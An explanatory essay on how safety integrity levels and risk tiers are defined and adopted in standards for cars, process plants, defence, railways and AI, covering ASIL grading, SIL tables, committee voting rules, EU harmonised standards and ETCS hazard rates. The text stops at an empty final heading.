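# How integrity levels and risk tiers are set in standards committees: cars, medical devices, railways and AI

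## What integrity levels are and how committees adopt them

An integrity level is a grade that engineers assign to a safety function, such as the braking of a car or the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant. It sets how dependable the function must be and how rigorously its makers must build it. A risk tier applies to a whole product, such as a medical device or an AI system, and determines which obligations the product must meet. IEC 61508, the general standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). Railway standards use the same four, with SIL 4 the most demanding. Carmakers use ISO 26262, an adaptation of IEC 61508 published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), with automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) that run from A up to D. Committees of experts wrote these scales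 and national standards bodies voted on them, so the levels reflect compromises among the participants as well as engineering judgments.

### Grading a brake before anyone designs it

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2011) places hazard analysis in the concept phase, before any hardware or software is designed. A team therefore has to grade a braking system from a description alone. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System* (Becker, Arthur and Brewer, 2018) did this for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), using an imaginary but typical system with antilock brakes, traction control and stability control.

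They listed 201 driving situations, built from six variables: speed, road surface, road geometry, manoeuvre, traffic and pedestrians. For each hazard, such as a car slowing down unintentionally, they rated how often a car is in each situation (exposure, E0 to E4), how badly a crash there would hurt people (severity, S0 to S3), and whether the people involved could still avoid the harm (controllability, C0 to C3). A table in ISO 26262 converts the three ratings into an ASIL, or into "QM", which means that ordinary quality management is enough. The hazard's grade is the worst result across all the situations.

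A hazard that could kill may end up at ASIL A or even QM if the situation is rare enough or the driver can easily recover. The same hazard can also get different grades in different systems. Unintended yaw, where the car rotates about its vertical axis, may rate lower as a brake fault than as a steering fault, because a driver whose brakes misbehave can still steer. Schrade's dissertation on electromechanical brakes assigns different levels to parts of a single function. The system must guarantee gentle braking at ASIL D, while hard braking generally gets a lower level. The likely reason is exposure, since people brake gently on every trip and hard only occasionally.

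### The bowtie

In *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*, Redmill (2000) drew the setting and use of integrity levels as a bowtie. On the left, a broad risk assessment narrows to a single level, which determines the methods, techniques and management procedures on the right that developers must use. In ISO 26262, the right side consists largely of tables that rate methods for each ASIL as "++" (highly recommended), "+" (recommended) or "o" (no recommendation either way). A team that uses other methods instead has to justify the substitution.

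An integrity level carries very little information about the risk behind it. A software team that receives "ASIL C" cannot tell whether the danger was moderate and common or terrible and rare. Redmill points out that levels are not necessary, since a team could pass the underlying risk figure straight to its developers. But levels are useful to a committee because they let it write the tables of requirements once, for four cases, without knowing anything about the products that will use them.

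It also means that a committee makes two separate kinds of decision, and can get one right and the other wrong. It decides how much danger calls for which level. It also decides which methods are good enough for that level, and Redmill calls these choices value judgements.

### Random and systematic failure

The right-hand side includes methods as well as failure rates because of how software fails. In June 2025 Volvo recalled 11,469 hybrid and electric cars in the United States. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V392* (2025), a driver who coasted downhill for at least a minute and a half, in a mode that slows the car through its electric motor, could press the brake pedal and get no brake pressure, without warning. Volvo knew of three accidents, none with injuries. NHTSA traced the defect to an over-the-air update meant to fix the rearview cameras.

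Nothing in these cars had worn out. Volvo put the share of recalled cars with the defect at 100 per cent. This was a systematic failure: a mistake in specification, design or software, which sits in every copy of the product and recurs whenever its conditions do. A random failure comes from wear or chance, as when a sensor dies. Engineers can estimate the rate of random failures from field data, and they can fit a second sensor. A second computer running Volvo's faulty software would have failed on the same hill at the same moment. (The recall papers give no ASIL for the software, so the case is no verdict on how anyone had graded it.)

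Redmill argues that probabilistic methods are valid for random failures but not for systematic ones, and software has only systematic failures. Testing software for long enough to be highly confident of a very low failure rate is also impractical. The standards therefore require rigour instead of measurement, with more review, testing and independent assessment at higher levels. More rigour should mean fewer mistakes, but how many fewer is unknown, so for software the failure rate attached to a level is only a target.

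A level is therefore a target, which is easy to forget once a system is finished. Redmill passes on a warning from two other engineers, Hamilton and Rees, against concluding that a team has built a SIL 3 system because the customer asked for one and the team followed the SIL 3 process. The team has the evidence that good practice expects for SIL 3 and an assessor's finding that it followed the process. These raise confidence in the system but usually don't show that it meets its target.

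Redmill also objects to suppliers who advertise "a SIL 3 pump". An integrity level belongs to a function in a particular application, and a pump that is safe enough in one plant may be dangerous in another. Similarly, dozens of a car's functions have ASILs, but the car as a whole does not. A risk tier, such as a pacemaker's device class, belongs to the product wherever it is used. Regulators need to grade products this way because they have to know before sale which procedure applies. The grading is coarse, since a product with one dangerous function and fifty harmless ones still gets a single tier.

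### From proposal to published standard

ISO and IEC long kept partly separate rules for writing standards. The Directives of ISO/IEC (2026) are the first common set, and ISO (2026) said they would take effect on 5 October 2026. The members of both organizations are national standards bodies. In each committee, some are participating members ("P-members"), who do the work, and others are observers. Most national bodies run a mirror committee at home, where companies, public authorities and academics decide the country's comments and vote. A company has no vote at the international level, but its engineers can sit in the mirror committee and in the group that writes the draft.

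A project starts with a proposal, preferably with a first draft attached. Two-thirds of the P-members voting must accept it, and at least four or five of them, depending on the size of the committee, must promise to provide experts. Those experts form or join a working group and write a working draft they agree on. The draft then goes to the whole committee for at least eight weeks of comments. The committee must respond to every comment, and it may go through several drafts before the chair decides it has reached consensus.

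Consensus here means general agreement, without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. It need not be unanimous. The committee's leadership decides who counts as an important part. Opponents have a right to be heard and to appeal, but they have no veto. If technical issues remain unresolved for a long time, the committee can publish a Technical Specification, which has less standing than a full standard, and try for a full standard later.

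The formal votes come next, first on an enquiry draft and then on a final draft. Europe's own bodies, CEN for most subjects and CENELEC for electrical ones, often adopt international standards under cooperation agreements with ISO and IEC. Their stages look much the same, but CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026) sets different rules for counting votes.

| | ISO and IEC | CEN | CENELEC |
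|---|---|---|---|
| Enquiry | 12 weeks | 12 weeks, or 16 on request | 12 weeks, or 16 on request |
| Final vote | 6 weeks | 8 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Needed to pass | Two-thirds of P-members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | 55% of votes in favour, from countries with 65% of the population of all countries voting | A simple majority of votes, and 71% of weighted votes |
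| Review | Within 5 years of a first edition; each confirmation lasts up to 12 more | At least every 5 years | At least every 5 years |

Abstentions do not count in any of these bodies, and ISO and IEC also exclude votes against that come without technical comments. Suppose that 30 P-members vote on an ISO draft, 20 for and 10 against. The draft fails on those votes alone, because a third of them are negative. If ten other national bodies also vote in favour, the negative votes fall to exactly a quarter and the draft passes. The two-thirds test is meant to stop observers from pushing through a draft that many P-members reject. In CEN, the population rule lets a few large countries block a text that most members support.

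When the European Commission has requested the standard, CEN and CENELEC count the votes twice, once for all members and once for Blue-type members, broadly the national bodies inside the EU's single market. CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy* explains the separate rules as a response to an EU regulation of 2022. If the full count fails but the Blue-type count succeeds, the draft passes. If the full count succeeds but the Blue-type count fails, the technical board discusses the draft, and without a consensus the Blue-type members decide.

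Anyone who wants to change the boundary of a level has to act early. ISO and IEC allow no technical changes once the final draft has passed, and comments made at that point wait for the next review. CEN and CENELEC permit small technical corrections, but only in exceptional cases. The next review may be years away, though it does come. The part of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) that assigns ASILs is the current edition and has the status "to be revised". The early stages are also the least visible, as CEN and CENELEC instruct their members not to pass working documents to outsiders. Historians of these scales therefore usually have only the finished table and must infer which others the committee considered.

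### How a standard acquires legal force in the EU

Most standards are voluntary, but in the EU some are voluntary in a special sense that dates from a 1985 reform called the New Approach. The legislature first passes a law that contains only "essential requirements", the results a product must achieve, and leaves the technical detail to standards. The European Commission explained the next steps in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who was looking into the standards for the EU's AI Act. The Commission sends a request to CEN, CENELEC or ETSI, the telecommunications standards body, which drafts the standard and votes on it. The Commission then checks the result against the law and the request and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

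A European standard written in response to such a request is a harmonised standard. Once it is cited in the Official Journal, products that follow it are presumed to conform to the legal requirements it covers. The European Commission says this shifts the burden of proof, so a public authority that doubts a product has to show that it breaks the law. A manufacturer may prove compliance some other way, but then the burden of proof is on the manufacturer.

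This gives the committee considerable power where the law is vague. If a law requires an "appropriate" degree of reliability and the standard defines that degree for each level, following the committee's definition becomes the safe choice for every manufacturer in the market. The EU's 2012 standardisation regulation calls for precise essential requirements so that standards bodies do not misread them. In the 2016 *James Elliott Construction* case, the EU's Court of Justice stressed the Commission's duty to monitor the drafting and verify the final text. Member states and the European Parliament can object to a standard after it is cited, and the Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw the reference. But the Commission told the Ombudsman that it may not interfere in the technical content as long as the standard meets its legal objectives. A disagreement about where a level should begin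 could easily count as technical content.

### Who fixes the tier

Different people often decide which systems belong in a tier and write the requirements for it. Under the AI Act, the legislature has defined which systems are high-risk. The Commission has asked the standards bodies for standards on ten subjects, from risk management to conformity assessment, but none covers which systems count as high-risk. In the United States, panels of outside experts advise the Food and Drug Administration on the class of each type of medical device, and the agency decides.

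A committee can also set the integrity level in the standard itself. Redmill describes a 1996 British defence standard, Def Stan 00-56, under which a function that is people's only protection against a catastrophic accident is SIL 4. The developers decide whether the accident counts as catastrophic, but if it does, the standard fixes the level.

ISO 26262 leaves much more to the manufacturer, who makes the three judgements and then reads the ASIL off the committee's table. Since more rigour costs more, the manufacturer has a reason to prefer the lower of two defensible answers. Other committees have tried to narrow the range of answers. *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2018), from SAE, the US-based society of automotive engineers, offers a method and example results for systems that control a vehicle's motion. It is a recommended practice and still leaves a good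 deal of discretion. For instance, Becker and colleagues put driving on ice in the lowest exposure class above "incredible" and dropped it from their list of situations, because they reasoned that wet and snowy roads would yield an ASIL at least as high. A company that sells most of its cars in northern Finland might put ice in a higher class, and the same table could then give a higher ASIL.

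## Choosing what the levels measure and how many there are

ISO 26262 gives every carmaker the same table, but IEC 61508 leaves its users more freedom. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft of a third edition, sets no SIL for any function and prescribes no method for finding one. The committee did settle what a level measures, where its boundaries lie and how many levels there are. Anyone drafting a new scheme has to make these choices first.

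### From a British booklet to an international standard

In the 1980s plant owners began to use computers for jobs that relays and relief valves had done, such as shutting down a burner or stopping a tank from overflowing. Many did it badly. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Electrical, Electronic and Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Control Systems* (2011) lists poorly thought-out computer control, poor workmanship, and documents that nobody had checked against the actual plant.

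Brazendale (1995), in *Standards for Computer Control in the Process Sector*, recounts that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, issued a small booklet called *Microprocessors in Industry* in 1981 and guidelines on programmable electronic systems in 1987. Responses to the guidelines showed a demand for one standard that any industry could use, and the IEC project grew out of that demand. Brazendale worked for HSE, so this is the regulator's own account.

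HSE also studied 34 incidents involving control systems. It traced 44 per cent of them to the specification and another 21 per cent to changes made after the system was in service. Brazendale concedes that 34 incidents are too few for statistical significance. But if the pattern is roughly right, a scale that graded only hardware reliability would not have covered the causes of most incidents. The certification company exida credits HSE's studies with promoting the "safety lifecycle", the idea that a standard should govern a system from first concept to scrapping.

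German engineers had meanwhile developed a way to grade risk without failure rates. DIN V 19250, a preliminary standard from the 1980s that never became a full one, sorted protective devices into eight requirement classes. A glossary entry from a manufacturer, DOLD's *Requirement class (AK)*, describes the class as essentially the extent of the damage multiplied by its probability. Engineers found the class with a risk graph, a decision tree that asked how bad the harm could be, how often people were in the danger zone, whether they could get out of the way, and how likely the event was if nothing prevented it. Each answer led to a branch, and the last branch ended at a class. Carmakers' ratings of severity, exposure and controllability measure many of the same things.

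In the United States, the work came from the chemical industry. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, published guidelines in 1993, and the Instrument Society of America (ISA) released its standard, S84.01, in February 1996. According to exida, much of the content of IEC 61508 came from the ISA committee and another German document, VDE 0801. Brazendale, writing while all of these were still drafts, saw them converging, with the hardware part of the IEC text resembling VDE 0801 and the American text closely aligned with the IEC's.

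The IEC draft was then numbered 1508. IEC planned to send all seven parts to national committees in July 1995, collect comments by mid-November and finish in 1997. The work took longer, and Control Global dates the published standard to 1998–2000. According to Process Engineering's *Safety standards* (2002), it replaced HSE's guidelines as the basis for design in Britain only around 2002. IEC (2010) published the second edition in April 2010, and it was still current in late 2026.

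### Two columns of numbers

In IEC 61508, a level measures how much a safety function must reduce risk. The standard expresses this in two ways because safety functions do two kinds of work.

An emergency shutdown system may sit idle for years. What matters is whether it works on the day the plant needs it, so its measure is the probability that it fails when called on. IEC calls this low demand mode and applies it to functions that face no more than one demand a year. Other functions act often or all the time, like a controller that keeps a machine's speed within safe limits. There a failure can lead straight to danger, and the measure is how often dangerous failures happen. Redmill reproduces both tables from the published standard:

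| SIL | Low demand: probability of failure on demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

(10⁻⁴ is one in 10,000. Each band includes its lower figure and stops just short of its upper one.)

The right-hand column looks 10,000 times stricter mostly because its figures are per hour. A year has 8,760 hours, which the committee rounds to 10,000. A shutdown system that faces exactly one demand a year and fails one time in 1,000 lets through one accident in 1,000 years. A continuous function that fails dangerously once in 1,000 years does the same. The columns are therefore equivalent at one demand a year, which is also the rate IEC uses to separate the two modes.

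Drafts of the standard gave the continuous column per year. Brazendale's 1995 table does this, as does the one in Wilson and Black (1997), *Emerging International Standards for Instrument Protection Systems Used in Safety Applications*, where the two columns contain identical figures. The committee switched to hours some time before publication, which made the limits slightly stricter. The worst permissible SIL 4 function went from one dangerous failure in 10,000 years to one in about 11,400. Neither paper mentions the coming switch, so we can only guess at the reason for it.

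The columns differ more the further the demand rate is from once a year. A SIL 3 shutdown system with one demand every ten years allows at most about one accident in 10,000 years, while a continuous SIL 3 function may allow one in a little over 1,000 years. Two functions with the same SIL can therefore leave people with quite different risks, so comparing SILs across a plant without checking the mode is misleading.

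### Working out a level

Suppose that the pressure in a chemical reactor runs out of control once every ten years on average, and that only an automatic shutdown then prevents an explosion. Suppose also that the highest tolerable frequency of explosions is 0.00005 a year, or one in 20,000 years. The shutdown faces 0.1 demands a year, so the highest tolerable probability of failure is:

0.00005 ÷ 0.1 = 0.0005

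The shutdown may fail one time in 2,000, which puts it in SIL 3. If the tolerable frequency were ten times higher, the shutdown could fail one time in 200 and would be SIL 2.

A change of less than a factor of ten can move the result to a different level, though. Doubling the tolerable frequency gives 0.001, the lowest figure in the SIL 2 band, while dividing it by five gives 0.0001, which is still SIL 3. How much an input matters depends on where in the band the result falls, and nobody can tell that from the level alone.

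An owner who wants a lower level could also claim a low demand rate, arguing that the plant's ordinary control system lets the pressure rise only once a century. Brazendale explains that the draft standard did not let owners claim a demand rate below one in ten years unless the control system had itself been through the IEC 1508 process. This rule is sensible because a lower estimate saves the owner money.

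Designers may also be tempted to split the job between two systems, but the benefit depends on how independent their failures are. Two shutdown systems that each fail one time in 200 are SIL 2. If their failures were independent, both would fail together one time in 40,000, which is in the SIL 4 range. But two systems often share a power supply, a maintenance crew or a mistaken specification. Under the draft, designers could "add" the SILs of two electronic protection systems only if the systems used different technologies, measured different things, were physically separate and met several more conditions. Otherwise, designers had to show by analysis that a shared failure was very much less likely than the target allowed. Redmill had heard people say that two SIL 2s make a SIL 3, and thought such rules of thumb dangerous.

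### Who supplies the tolerable figure

The example needed a tolerable frequency of explosions, which IEC 61508 does not provide. Brazendale explains that the appropriate level of safety is a legal issue outside the standard's scope. The ILO Encyclopaedia lists sources a plant might use instead, including the law, the regulator's guidance, industry standards, and agreement between the parties involved.

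This was as much a compromise as a principle. Wilson worked for HSE and Black for the oil company BP, and their paper gives an unusually frank account of the drafters' disagreements. They write that most of the difficulties were not technical. Countries had different laws on risk, industries had different practices and different relations with their regulators, and some people worried that existing plants would have to meet the new standard. Expectations ranged from a standard that would set absolute levels of risk to one that would avoid the subject, and Wilson and Black considered neither option viable. Some countries also doubted that risk assessment was within the working group's competence.

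The group decided to require every user to determine a SIL, and with it the amount of risk reduction, but did not require anyone to assess the absolute level of risk. Where industries disagreed about method, the drafters often put the alternatives in an annex that is guidance only. Wilson and Black warn readers not to assume that all the options are equal or that each satisfies every country's law. One of the risk graphs, for example, came from the machinery sector and might not suit chemical plants. They don't say why, but the reason is probably scale, since a press usually injures its operator and a toxic release can reach a town. They also note that a risk graph may deliver only the minimum level of safety. The user would still have to show that the risk was as low as reasonably practicable, which Redmill says is a legal requirement in the UK.

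American companies had another reason to like a scale of risk reduction. According to an ISA article, publishing the inherent risk of a process was almost a stumbling block for the US standard. A SIL avoids that disclosure because an outsider cannot use it to work out how dangerous the process is. This probably helped get the standard adopted. The article treats it as a brilliant solution, but people who live near the plant might disagree.

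The working group also considered extending the approach to environmental damage, perhaps with separate "environmental integrity levels", and the group writing the process-industry version debated levels for protecting equipment. Wilson and Black thought that a wider scale would create a larger market for graded equipment and so lower its cost. But some members felt that protecting a company's own assets was up to the company, and long-term environmental effects are hard to evaluate. The 2025 draft uses a single scale for harm to people and the environment, and companies may also use it to protect equipment.

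### Grading by severity instead

Britain's Ministry of Defence chose a different measure. Its 1996 standard, Def Stan 00-56, grades the only function protecting people against an accident, or the first such function, by how severe the accident would be. The function gets SIL 4 if the accident would be catastrophic, SIL 3 if critical and SIL 2 if marginal. How often the function will be needed does not affect its level.

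The reactor shows how far apart the two approaches can be. Keep the tolerable frequency at 0.00005 explosions a year, assume that the explosion counts as catastrophic and that the shutdown is the only protection, and vary only how often the pressure runs out of control:

| Demand on the shutdown | Tolerable probability of failure | IEC 61508 | Def Stan 00-56 (1996) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 0.00005 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 |
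| Once in 10 years | 0.0005 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
| Once in 100 years | 0.005 | SIL 2 | SIL 4 |
| Once in 1,000 years | 0.05 | SIL 1 | SIL 4 |

The defence standard does account for frequency, using a matrix that combines four categories of severity with six of probability to decide whether a risk is tolerable. It also limits how far designers can claim that a function reduces the probability of an accident, however reliable its makers believe it to be. For a SIL 4 function, the limit is "remote". Redmill gives the example of a catastrophic risk that must be reduced from "probable" to "improbable", the category below "remote". One function cannot do this at any SIL, so the designers have to add a second, whose SIL depends on the severity of the accident and on how often the first function fails.

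Def Stan 00-56 defines a SIL as an indicator of the protection needed against systematic failure. If the level specifies how much care to take, it is reasonable for the standard to base it on the harm a failure could cause. The objection is that a mistake in a shutdown system only hurts people when the plant needs the shutdown, so a company with a limited budget would save more lives by spending it on systems that are needed often.

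That objection is right if the company knows how frequent the demands are, but Redmill doubts that it often does. To place a function in low demand mode, a team must believe that the plant and its control system together fail dangerously no more than once a year. Redmill considers even that to be at the limit of what testing can practically establish, unless many copies of the same plant are running. A refinery with decades of records can estimate the frequency well, but for a new technology the estimate may be little better than a guess, and an error by a factor of 100 moves the IEC level by two steps. Severity is usually easier to judge, but relying on it leads to a lot of SIL 4 work to prevent accidents that would never have happened anyway.

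### Why four

The 1993 draft described in the ILO Encyclopaedia already had four levels. It is much less clear why the committee chose four. Brazendale presents the four levels without explaining the number, as do Wilson and Black, who go through the committee's disputes one by one and mention none about it. Bell and Reinert abridged the draft's annex on risk in *Risk and system integrity concepts for safety-related control systems* (1993) and changed its wording in places to represent their own views better, so the ideas were evidently still open to argument that year. Bell later wrote a history of the field, *Safety critical systems* (2017), which he calls essentially a personal account.

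In *On the Safe Side* (2022), an interview with two engineers from the industrial sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, Stefanie Arnold says that the eight requirement classes of the German standard DIN V 19250 led to the four SILs. This lineage is plausible, since risk graphs were included in the IEC draft. But her account is a recollection from a German company decades later, and it does not explain why eight classes became four levels instead of five or six.

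The choice of four levels may have a simpler explanation. IEC 61508 does not cover functions that need less integrity than SIL 1, so the scale begins at one failure in ten demands. At the other end, nobody may claim better than one failure in 100,000 demands for a single system. These limits are a factor of 10,000 apart, so if the committee fixed them first and wanted each level to be ten times stricter than the last, it needed four levels. It could equally have chosen four levels first and adjusted the limits to fit.

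IEC does give a reason for the upper limit. According to the 2025 draft, it represents what relatively complex systems, such as programmable electronics, can achieve "at the present time", and simple systems might do better. Brazendale had already reported the same limit for a single system in 1995. Even below that limit, a team following the 1995 draft could not claim SIL 3 or SIL 4, the top of the scale, on a theoretical calculation alone. It needed components with a long record in similar conditions, and failure data from relevant use instead of generic tables.

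The American process-industry standard, S84.01, took over the SILs from the IEC draft but left out SIL 4, according to Instrumentation Tools' *Safety System Standards*. The severity matrix from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, which Brazendale reprints, also stops at SIL 3. For accidents that would be both extensive and highly likely, its note warns that one SIL 3 system does not reduce the risk enough and that the plant needs further measures. This amounts to advice to change the plant rather than demand more of the electronics. ISA gained the fourth level in 2004, when it adopted IEC 61511, the process-industry version of IEC 61508, with one added sentence.

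A scale needs only as many levels as its designers can tell apart in practice. *Reliability, Maintainability and Risk* justifies discrete levels by the need to rank the qualitative activities that guard against systematic failures. By that reasoning, the draft's four levels needed four distinct sets of activities. Brazendale printed an extract on software design that rates five techniques, from coding standards to formal methods (mathematical proofs that a program meets its specification), and the ratings for SIL 2 and SIL 3 are identical. The hardware requirements did distinguish the two levels, for instance in how many simultaneous faults a system with weak self-diagnosis had to survive, and other software tables may have done so too. But on this evidence, the committee found it easier to divide a logarithmic scale into four bands than to specify four distinct sets of software techniques.

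Four also seems to have been the usual number of levels in Britain. Def Stan 00-56 had four, and the British motor industry's 1994 guidelines had four above level zero. Committees that share members and read the same material tend to arrive at similar scales. None of these documents shows that anyone tested four levels against three or five.

### The third edition

IEC circulated a draft of the third edition for comment and vote between February and May 2025. The draft keeps both SIL tables and both limits. Voting on the final text closed on 13 November 2026, but the edition was still listed as in development (IEC, 2026). The 61508 Association expects it to appear in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

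Most of the changes in Part 1 concern the people and the process. It sets more detailed requirements for competence and for the independence of those who check the work, and distinguishes more clearly between the SIL that a function requires and the "systematic capability" that its makers have achieved. The methods for finding a SIL have hardly changed. Part 5, which contains them, has updated references and fits better with the other parts. IEC still describes its methods as simplified illustrations, not a definitive account.

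The new edition also includes AI in its scope for the first time. It uses a separate scheme that sorts AI software into three technology classes by how well existing safety methods can handle it. In the 2025 draft, IEC 61508 applies on its own to class I software, and with extra requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440 to class II. The draft provides no such route for class III software, though a SIL can still apply to the hardware that runs it.

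## Tying levels to a tolerable rate of harm: railways

IEC 61508 leaves its users to decide how much risk is tolerable. Europe's railway standards use the same SILs but require the railway to state its decision as a tolerable hazard rate, the highest frequency at which a dangerous condition may occur. Anyone can then trace a SIL back to an amount of harm and see how many debatable choices link the two.

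### From a hazard rate to a SIL

CENELEC split railway safety across three standards. EN 50126 covers the whole railway system and its safety targets. EN 50129 covers electronic signalling equipment, and EN 50128 covered software until EN 50716 replaced it in 2023. Railway News' *EN 50129* (2026) notes that a signalling system's safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe, typically refers to all three.

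Two parties share the work of getting from a rate to SIL. CENELEC's *Railway applications*, a technical report on allocating safety requirements, gives the first half to the railway authority, which analyses the risks and specifies a tolerable hazard rate for each hazard. The supplier then designs the system, works out which failures could cause each hazard, and shares the hazard's rate among the functions involved. As the forerunner of that report, *Railway applications* (2001), puts it, the supplier finally translates each rate into a SIL "using the SIL table":

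| SIL | Tolerable hazard rate, per hour and per function | Roughly one dangerous failure in |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |

These are IEC's figures for continuous functions, and again each band includes its lower figure but not its upper one. The railway standards have no second column for functions that act only on demand, so a given SIL always means the same range of rates, though that range is still wide. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railway uses of AI, equates SIL 4 with one failure in 100,000 years, which is true only near the strict end of the band.

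As in IEC 61508, the rate covers only random failures, and the methods the standards prescribe for each SIL have to prevent systematic ones.

### Three national principles

Britain, France and Germany each used a different principle to decide what rate of harm is tolerable. The 1999 edition of EN 50126 described all three principles in an informative annex but did not require any of them.

British law requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). A railway must take each further safety measure unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Some risks are too high to be justified by the cost of reducing them, and some are so low that the regulator expects no detailed argument. In the wide range between them, no fixed number determines when a railway has done enough.

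Under the French principle, *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("overall at least as good"), a new system must be at least as safe as a comparable existing one. Because the comparison is overall, designers may accept more risk from one hazard if they make up for it elsewhere. The target tightens as railways get safer, but the principle is little help for a system that has no predecessor.

Germany's principle, minimum endogenous mortality, starts from the death rate of the age group least likely to die, children between 5 and 15. EN 50126 puts this at 0.0002 deaths per person per year, and a new technical system must not raise it noticeably. The usual calculation assumes that a person is exposed to about twenty technical systems, so each may add a twentieth, or 5 per cent:

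0.0002 × 0.05 = 0.00001 deaths per person per year

Five per cent of 0.0002 is one death a year among 100,000 people. The 5 per cent comes from a round guess about how many systems surround a person and has nothing to do with trains. Child mortality in Germany is now well below 0.0002, so the starting figure is best treated as a convention.

A British railway therefore needs cost estimates and a French one needs the safety record of an older system, while a German one can start with a constant. EN 50126 could accommodate all three because its procedures begin only after someone has supplied a tolerable rate.

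### Ten hazards or a hundred

Suppose that a railway adopts the German budget of 0.00001 deaths per person per year. A regular passenger spends 500 hours a year on trains, the analysts have listed ten hazards, and each time a hazard occurs the passenger has a 10 per cent chance of dying. The calculation takes three steps:

- Budget per hour of travel: 0.00001 ÷ 500 = 2 × 10⁻⁸ deaths
- Share of each hazard: 2 × 10⁻⁸ ÷ 10 = 2 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour
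- Tolerable hazard rate: 2 × 10⁻⁹ ÷ 0.1 = 2 × 10⁻⁸ occurrences per hour

A tolerable rate of 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour corresponds to SIL 3, assuming that one function controls each hazard. If the analysts had divided the same dangers into a hundred hazards, the tolerable rate for each would be a tenth of that, 2 × 10⁻⁹, and every function would need SIL 4. With a thousand hazards, the rate would be below the lowest in the table, even though the trains and the tolerable number of deaths would be the same.

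Splitting the budget equally is also only a habit. If one of the ten hazards in the earlier example gets half the budget, its tolerable rate rises to 10⁻⁷, which is SIL 2. The other nine share the remaining half, at about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ each, which is still SIL 3. This makes one function cheaper to develop without moving any other up a level, so a supplier who knows which function is expensive has a reason to want the larger share for it.

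The tolerable hazard rate also depends on whose risk is being calculated. For a train driver who spends 2,000 hours a year on board, with the same risk budget and ten hazards, the rate is 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which corresponds to SIL 4. A tolerable hazard rate is hard to interpret without the exposure, the list of hazards and the share of the budget given to each.

### The same hazards in Germany and Britain

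Agreeing on a list of hazards is therefore an obvious first step towards comparable levels, and Europe's railways tried it for the European Train Control System (ETCS), which supervises a train's speed and stops it if necessary. The EEIG ERTMS Users Group's *Justification Report for the Safety Requirements and Requirements to Safety Analysis* (2005) contains a common list of 29 hazards. The group, a joint body of railways, wanted to attach a common tolerable hazard rate (THR) to each but did not manage to, so it printed a German and a British example instead. It warns in the introduction that the rest of the text reads "as if harmonised THR's have been achieved".

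The German railway company, Deutsche Bahn (DB), worked downwards from a tolerable risk for ETCS of 0.23 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per person per hour, which it had taken from accident statistics. Its pilot line used only some of the functions of ETCS, so it received 70 per cent of the budget. DB reserved a tenth of that for random failures and handling errors, and divided the result equally among 13 hazards:

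0.23 × 10⁻⁹ × 0.7 × 0.1 ÷ 13 = 1.24 × 10⁻¹² deaths per person per hour

It then divided that figure by the chance that a passenger would die in the resulting accident. At 200 km/h this chance was usually 1 per cent, which gives a tolerable hazard rate of 1.24 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, eight times stricter than the strictest figure in the SIL table. At 40 km/h the chance was 0.04 per cent and the tolerable rate was 3.1 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which falls within SIL 4.

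DB's starting budget is almost 90 times smaller than the 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour in the previous example. We would expect some gap, because ETCS is only one part of a railway. But DB also started from accident statistics, which is closer to the French principle than to the German constant.

The British engineers went through the list hazard by hazard and gave a reason for each figure:

| Hazard | Germany, at 200 km/h | Britain | British reason |
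|---|---|---|---|
| System wrongly authorises a train to move | 1.24 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁹ | The most that is realistically attainable |
| System does not withdraw permission in time | 1.24 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁴ | Staff also use voice radio, and a stricter figure would make the radio network much more expensive |
| System does not enforce the speed limit at track works | 1.61 × 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁷ | The hazard concerns track workers only |
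| Parked vehicle's air brake is not on | 1.24 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁴ | Safety lies in the braking system itself |

The two countries' rates for the second hazard differ by a factor of about 800,000. The gap reflects different assumptions, so it doesn't measure how much each country valued its passengers. DB assumed that every occurrence of a hazard leads to the worst accident that could follow. The British team took into account the protection provided by voice radio, operating rules and drivers who know the route. For most speed limits it set two rates, 10⁻⁷ for failing to stop a small excess over the limit and 10⁻⁹ for failing to stop a large one.

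The British table gives unusually candid reasons for its rates. It generally justifies a figure of 10⁻⁹ as the highest integrity that anyone can realistically achieve, and it cites cost for the late withdrawal of permission. Nobody had calculated these rates from a tolerable number of deaths. This is respectable under ALARP, which takes cost and feasibility into account, but the apparent precision of 10⁻⁹ hides it.

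When DB's supplier analysed the actual causes of the hazards, the requirements turned out to be stricter than necessary by up to a factor of ten, which is a whole SIL. This was partly because a few causes contributed to several hazards and the method had counted them repeatedly. The EEIG ERTMS Users Group concluded that the overall risk is the fundamental value and that its distribution among hazards may change with the design.

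### How the EU arrived at two targets

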